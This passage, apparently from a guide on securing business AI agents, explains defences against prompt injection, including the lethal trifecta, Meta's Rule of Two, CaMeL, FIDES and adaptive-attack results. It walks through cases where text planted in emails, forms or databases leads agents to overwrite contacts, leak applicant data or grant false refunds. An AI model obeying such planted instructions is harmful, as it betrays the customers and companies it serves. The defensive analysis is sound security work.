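An agent can finish a run before anyone has opened the alert. Even the employee in the Einstein demonstration, who was using the assistant at the time, couldn't stop it before it overwrote the contacts. Pausing the agent is still worthwhile, because the same message may start other runs and the attacker may send more. Before switching the agent back on, the retailer should set aside the suspicious message and any others waiting in the mailbox, or the agent may process them as new work.

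## Limits set outside the model

A tired reviewer can approve the wrong action, and a program that checks tool calls can make mistakes. A company can rule out some actions altogether, as Contoso does by giving its invoice agent no tool for making payments.

A structural limit is a rule that ordinary software enforces whatever the model outputs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) sorts defences against prompt injection by where they intervene. Training changes the model. Filters and prompting change the model's input, for instance by removing suspicious text or marking a passage as untrusted. System-level defences restrict what the agent can do. The first two depend on a model behaving as trained, so neither gives a firm guarantee.

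A check that runs outside the agent is not necessarily a structural limit. Anthropic's automatic check in Claude Code can block a command, but a model decides whether to do so. A lookup, by contrast, can enforce a rule that the agent may write only to addresses in the customer table. A good test for a structural limit is whether someone could change the outcome by rewording the email.

### The lethal trifecta

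The phrase "lethal trifecta" comes from Simon Willison, a software developer who also coined the term "prompt injection". Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. A model may follow instructions in anything it reads, and it can't reliably tell whose instructions they are.
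2. The company should therefore assume that whoever writes the untrusted content may control the agent.
3. Someone who controls the agent can steal data only if the agent can reach the data and send it out.
4. Taking away any one of the three abilities prevents the theft, even if the model obeys the attacker completely.

A company can apply this argument without relying on benchmarks of how often attacks succeed, but it only works if the company finds every way data can leave the system. Willison counts links and images as well as email, and SalesBleed showed how easily a vendor can miss one.

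In a later post, Willison (2025) says that the ability to send data out is generally the easiest of the three to remove. Teaching slides from UT Austin note that the task often requires one of the abilities, such as reading untrusted text, and advise removing a different one. An agent that answers strangers' email needs two, because it must read their messages and send replies, so the retailer can only restrict its access to private data, for example to the account of the customer who wrote.

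### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends Willison's idea. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it changes state or communicates externally.

Under Meta's rule, an agent that needs all three shouldn't run autonomously and requires human approval or "another reliable means of validation". Meta borrowed the rule's form from Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, which warns browser developers against combining untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

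A company can restrict a property without removing it. In Meta's example, a spam message contains instructions for an email assistant to forward the user's private mail. The attack fails if the assistant reads mail only from trusted senders, if it has no access to private data, or if it can send new mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule because it covers changes to data as well as theft. But he noted that Meta's diagram called combining A and C "safe", although an agent that reads strangers' text and changes things can do harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes every sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only systems that aren't sensitive. Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

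### An agent that only changes records

Suppose the retailer has an agent that reads web forms and updates contact details in the CRM. It can't send email, load images or post links.

| | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Reads strangers' forms | Yes | Yes |
| Can reach the customer records | Yes | Yes |
| Third property | Sends data out: **no** | Changes state: **yes** |
| Result | No warning | Needs supervision |

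A stranger could still get this agent to overwrite every customer's email address, as Zenity's researchers did with Einstein. A company that checked only for the trifecta would miss this danger. It might also be wrong to rule out data theft. The agent can't send data out, but other programs that rely on its records can. For example, the invoicing software would later send customers' invoices to the new addresses.

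Ayzenberg's clarification matters for an agent that can write to the contacts table but not read it. Someone who took B to mean only private data would count two properties and let the agent run. But if the table itself is a sensitive system, the agent has all three.

On this broader reading, however, nearly every agent that reads outside messages and writes to a CRM breaks the Rule of Two. The rule treats adding a comment to a case the same as changing a supplier's bank details. It is good for flagging risk, but it doesn't help a company choose between safeguards. Meta concedes that the rule fits background processes badly, because human approval can be disruptive or ineffective in them.

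Counting by session also misses stored injections. If a company trusts its own database, an agent that reads a saved web-form comment while working only in the CRM appears to have access to sensitive data (B) and the ability to act (C), but no untrusted input (A). The internal coding agent in Meta's example avoids this mistake by filtering data by author.

### Fewer triggers, tools and recipients

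The simplest structural limits already exist. To protect data, Microsoft recommends narrowing what activates an event trigger, and it lets administrators block event triggers altogether. Contoso could set its invoice agent to start only for email from suppliers listed in its own table, so a stranger's email would never reach the model. This wouldn't work for a public support address, which has to accept email from strangers.

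The principle of least privilege is to give a program only the access its job requires. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) applies it using seL4, an operating system kernel, which is the core software that controls what programs can access. The model sees every available function, but the agent has permission to use only some of them. If planted text leads the model to call any other function, the kernel blocks the call. The researchers test this on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides attacks in the data of simulated office, banking, travel and Slack tasks. For each task, they grant the functions used in the benchmark's own solution. Customer emails come with no such solution, so someone must work out in advance which functions each kind of email requires.

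A model can also select the tools. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) tested a defence in which the model discards the tools it doesn't need before it starts work. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, this cut successful AgentDojo attacks from 152 to 20. The other 20 presumably used tools that the task needed.

Fixing the recipient limits the damage an agent can do with an email tool it is allowed to use. If ordinary software always sends the reply to the address on file, the model cannot choose the recipient. A hijacked agent could still leak another customer's details in a reply to Ms Ortiz, but an attacker posing as her would receive nothing. This protection fails if the same agent can change the address on file, so the retailer has to restrict address changes too.

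### CaMeL

In 2023 Willison suggested the Dual LLM pattern, which splits an agent between two models. A privileged model plans the work without reading any outside text. That text goes only to a quarantined model, which has no tools and so can't act on an instruction planted in it.

Debenedetti and colleagues turned this pattern into a system called CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

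1. The privileged model reads the trusted request and writes a plan as a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It stores the results in variables that the privileged model doesn't see.
3. When the program has to make sense of free text, it passes the text to the quarantined model, which returns a value such as a name or a date.
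4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the inputs and these records, and allows or refuses the call.

Separating the models gives what Peters-Gill and colleagues call control-flow integrity, which means the run can follow only the paths in a plan based only on trusted information. For example, an email can't add a knowledge search to a plan that doesn't include one.

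But an email can still change a value. In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, a plan reads messages in a chat channel, has the quarantined model extract Bob's email address, and sends an invitation to that address. If a planted message makes the quarantined model return someone else's address, the plan runs as written and the invitation goes to the wrong person. CaMeL needs the policies in the last step to prevent this, for example by refusing recipients that come from an untrusted source.

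Outside text can also decide which branch of a plan the agent takes. Suppose the retailer's plan offers a replacement if the kettle is under warranty and a repair quote if it isn't. If the program takes the purchase date from the email, the sender can get a free kettle by giving a false date. CaMeL would count this run as correct because both branches were in the plan.

An event-triggered agent has no user request, so it can use its standing instructions instead. For a narrow job, every email might need the same plan, so an engineer could check that plan once and reuse it. This would be close to older automation, except that a language model would read the messages. For a general support inbox, the retailer could write plans for returns, late deliveries and address changes, let the quarantined model choose among them, and send everything else to an employee.

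### How one agent can undo another's protection

CaMeL's guarantee fails if outside text ends up in the trusted request. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that this can happen by accident when several CaMeL agents work together. In their test, a user asked for a summary of job applicants and wanted it sent to a colleague on Slack. The researchers had placed an instruction in the applicant database. One agent fetched the records, and a coordinating agent had the quarantined model summarise them. Neither agent changed its plan, but the coordinating agent then included the summary in its instruction to a third agent, whose privileged model treated the whole text as a request from its user. The third agent sent the Slack message and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

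The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each agent separate inputs for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects an instruction that contains anything from a tool's output. This matters for customer service because vendors already describe case agents that call a second agent to check a warranty.

The researchers compared the designs on a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, with 949 attacks for each model and design. They used no policies, so the results measure only how well CaMeL protects the sequence of actions.

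| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These attacks never worked on GPT-5.5, even without CaMeL. The researchers warn that this doesn't prove the model is immune, since the benchmark may not contain strong enough attacks. For the best models, the argument for CaMeL therefore depends almost entirely on its guarantee against attacks that nobody has written yet, rather than on the results in this table.

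Agents complete fewer tasks under that guarantee. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of professional tasks for several agents, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the loss was 13.4 points. Multi-CaMeL lowered the share by a further 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two models. One difficulty is that the privileged model has to write its program before it sees any results, so it needs the exact format of every tool's output in advance. The researchers had to add descriptions of these formats to the benchmarks. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL significantly slower than lighter defences based on prompts or filters.

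### FIDES

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, a system that lets the agent plan as it goes. It uses information-flow control, an older technique in which software labels data and restricts where it can go.

An integrity label marks a value as trusted or untrusted. A confidentiality label lists who may read it. If the agent combines two values, the result is untrusted if either of them was, and only people who could read both may read the result. For a summary of two documents with readers {A, B, C} and {B, C, D}, the allowed readers are

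{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}.

The model's input has a label too. If it contains an untrusted email, everything the model proposes afterwards counts as untrusted, because nobody can be sure which part of the input influenced the proposal. An agent under strict policies could then do very little after reading its first email. FIDES gets around this by hiding the email:

1. The software stores the untrusted text in a variable, and the planning model sees only the variable's name.
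2. If the planning model needs to know something about the text, it has an isolated model answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no, or one item from a list.
3. The planning model reads the short answer and chooses the next tool call.
4. Before the call runs, a policy engine checks the labels. It allows a consequential action only if the action is trusted, and an outgoing message only if every recipient may read its contents.

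A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, and a choice among eight complaint categories carries three (log₂ 8 = 3). That is too little to contain an instruction, so a policy may let the agent act on such answers. But the hotel buyer could still gain a lot of money from a single false answer, such as a "yes" to whether the sales director approved the buyer's discount.

Costa and colleagues prove that the labels can enforce explicit secrecy, meaning confidential data can't flow directly into a place where it isn't allowed. But someone who observes the agent's choices may still learn something about that data. If the retailer's agent replies at once to most customers but sends suspected fraudsters to an employee, a delayed reply reveals the suspicion. Preventing all such leaks would in effect require forbidding the agent from doing anything visible to outsiders after it reads confidential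 data.

The following results are for GPT-4o on AgentDojo. The share of completed tasks is a simple average across the four simulated settings, measured without attacks.

| | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no policies | 152 | 84% |
| Basic agent with policies | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES, no policies | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES with policies | 0 | 50% |

The policies stop the remaining attacks, and hiding the text recovers some of the lost usefulness. Half the tasks still fail, some for good reason, since many of the banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policies are meant to prevent. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, handled the hidden variables better than GPT-4o and completed 68% of the travel tasks, compared with 41% for GPT-4o. Both models are old, and Peters-Gill and colleagues also found smaller losses with stronger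 models, so the loss of usefulness will probably keep shrinking.

The zeros depend on correct labels. AgentDojo doesn't label data as trusted or untrusted, so the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A company doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use. If it labels the notes field in its CRM as trusted because employees write there, and forgets that text from a web form goes there too, FIDES will treat a stranger's text as trusted.

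### Successors in 2026

CaMeL and FIDES check each tool call when it is about to run. The kettle agent might open a case and create a task before a policy blocks the reply, leaving the customer without an answer and the returns team with a task to cancel. CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL, examines the whole plan before any tool runs. It translates the plan into a map of all the states the program could reach and searches every path for violations of rules like this one:

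AG(send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted)).

AG means "at every point on every path", and "tainted" means that a value comes from an untrusted source. The rule allows payments only if neither the recipient nor the amount is tainted. CaMeLoT can also require that something eventually happens, for example that every case the agent opens ends in a reply or a handover to an employee. If a plan breaks a rule, the privileged model gets a description of the faulty path and tries again. The method sometimes rejects a safe plan because it considers ways of running loops that would never occur in practice.

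*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) presents PRUDENTIA, a planner that takes security policies into account when choosing its steps. It completed more tasks and relied less on human oversight than earlier systems that enforced the same policies without giving them to the planner. Needing less oversight is especially useful for an unattended agent, because a blocked call might otherwise wait until morning for an employee.

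### The faulty kettle under hard limits

To handle complaints about kettles, the retailer can decide where each piece of information may come from and have ordinary software enforce that decision. It doesn't need the full system described above.

| Information | Permitted source |
|---|---|
| Product and serial number | The email, if they match an order in the sender's account |
| Description of the fault | The email, saved as untrusted text |
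| Purchase date and warranty | The retailer's records |
| Customer's addresses | The account, with changes only after the customer signs in |
| Refund or discount | The retailer's rules or an employee |
| Recipient of the reply | The email address on file |
| Wording of the reply | A template with the product and a return number filled in |

The agent needs tools to look up the sender's orders, check the warranty, open a case, create a returns task and send the template. The software supplies the account number for each call, so the model can't look up anyone else's account.

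The template makes the agent less helpful. A customer who also asks whether the kettle is safe to use in the meantime gets only the standard return instructions. The retailer could have the quarantined model flag such questions for an employee, but this would add work, and the model would miss some questions.

A sender can still lie within the permitted fields. For example, a customer may report a leak in a kettle that works. Her serial number is real, the warranty is valid and the description is plausible, so every rule allows the claim. The retailer will discover the lie when someone inspects the returned kettle, as it would have before it used an agent. It should therefore wait for that inspection before sending a replacement, or at least limit how many claims an account can make.

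Planted text can also distort what employees read without causing a forbidden action. Costa and colleagues mention an email that gets the quarantined model to produce an empty summary. At the retailer, a summary could leave out that the kettle gave someone an electric shock. The agent would open the right case and send the right reply, but the returns team would treat the complaint as routine. Employees therefore need easy access to the original message.

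An injection stored in the fault description could still reach a less restricted agent. The CRM therefore has to keep the "untrusted" label with the text, and the next agent's software has to enforce it.

These rules would have kept the hotel buyer's 30% out of the discount field, but they wouldn't by themselves have stopped a summary from including the claim that the sales director had agreed to it.

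### Adaptive attackers

Filters and training interfere much less with an agent's work, so a company might prefer them if they were reliable enough. But much of the evidence for them comes from tests against fixed lists of attacks, which developers can tune a defence to stop.

In October 2025, 14 researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published *The Attacker Moves Second*. They tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks by letting attackers revise their attempts against each one. Attackers' success rates against most of the defences were originally reported as near zero. Against revised attacks, most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time, as Willison reports. The attack success rate against SecAlign, the specially trained model that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian later tested on business emails, rose from 5% to 96%. Participants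 in a 500-person competition defeated every defence they faced.

The tested defences relied on prompting, training, filtering models or secret knowledge. The results count against relying on a single filter, but they don't show how well structural limits such as CaMeL's would resist attacks.

The 2026 evidence is somewhat better for defenders. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates attacks, attacks succeeded at most 6.4% of the time against the defences CaMeL and DRIFT. AttriGuard also did much better than other defences against an adaptive attacker. But Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large adaptive test in which some attacks worked on every leading undefended model.

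### Layers of defence or hard limits

When OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, said the company had trained the model to ignore malicious instructions, added overlapping guardrails and set up a rapid response to new attacks. He still called prompt injection an "unsolved security problem". Willison was sceptical of the guardrails but praised the rapid response, because a company that serves many users can spot a new attack on one of them and protect the rest.

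The Economist made a more general case for layers of defence, comparing AI developers with Victorian engineers, who built bridges stronger than necessary because they couldn't be sure of the quality of their iron. Willison replied that this doesn't work for security, because an attacker will look for the 1% of cases in which the defence fails.

The disagreement is partly about whether the layers fail independently. If two filters each miss 5% of attacks, and their misses are unrelated, only 0.25% of attacks (0.05 × 0.05) get past both. But an attacker can keep rewriting an email until it passes both filters, so the true figure could be far higher.

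Willison's argument is strongest where one successful attack would be a disaster, such as the theft of a whole customer database, and weaker where the result is an unnecessary task on the returns team's list, which an employee can delete. Structural limits also can't detect a dishonest fault description or a summary that leaves out something important, but a filter or a better model can help with these. It makes sense to use hard limits for bulk data, money and contact details, and filters and training for text that the agent has to read. Meta likewise describes its rule as a supplement to other protections.

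Hard limits can fail too. In ForcedLeak, Salesforce's list of trusted domains worked as written, but nobody had removed the expired one.

### What companies actually configure

In February 2026 Microsoft published a list of ten common mistakes companies make when setting up agents. It begins with a hypothetical case that Microsoft says is familiar. Someone on a support team builds a help-desk agent, connects it to internal customer tables and turns off the login requirement because the agent is only for colleagues. Microsoft says this simple agent has more than half of the ten problems, and that security staff rarely get any signal when someone creates one like it.

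Several of the mistakes are the reverse of the designs above:

| Design | Mistake on Microsoft's list |
|---|---|
| Fixed recipients | The model chooses the recipient and content of an email during the run |
| Least privilege | The agent uses its maker's access, or keeps connections it no longer needs |
| Known users | Anyone with the link can use the agent |
| A plan based on trusted instructions | The agent has no standing instructions |
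| Regular maintenance | The agent's owner has left the company |

Most of these come from convenience. Makers add an email tool for testing or notifications and never restrict the recipient. They use their own login during development and forget to change it. Microsoft's article is inconsistent about the default login. It says that maker credentials are the default for certain tools, but also that Copilot Studio uses end-user credentials by default, so a company should check which credentials each tool uses.

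Microsoft doesn't say how common each mistake is, and its advice promotes its own security product, Defender. But the list suggests that many companies could make their agents much safer without a system like CaMeL. In Copilot Studio, a maker can add a Power Automate flow as an agent action. The flow could look up the customer's address and send the reply, so the model never chooses the recipient.

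Some of Microsoft's remedies are only warnings. A maker who turns off the login requirement sees one warning while building the agent and another when publishing it, and can ignore both. Administrators can take this decision away from makers by setting a company-wide policy that blocks agents that don't require a login.
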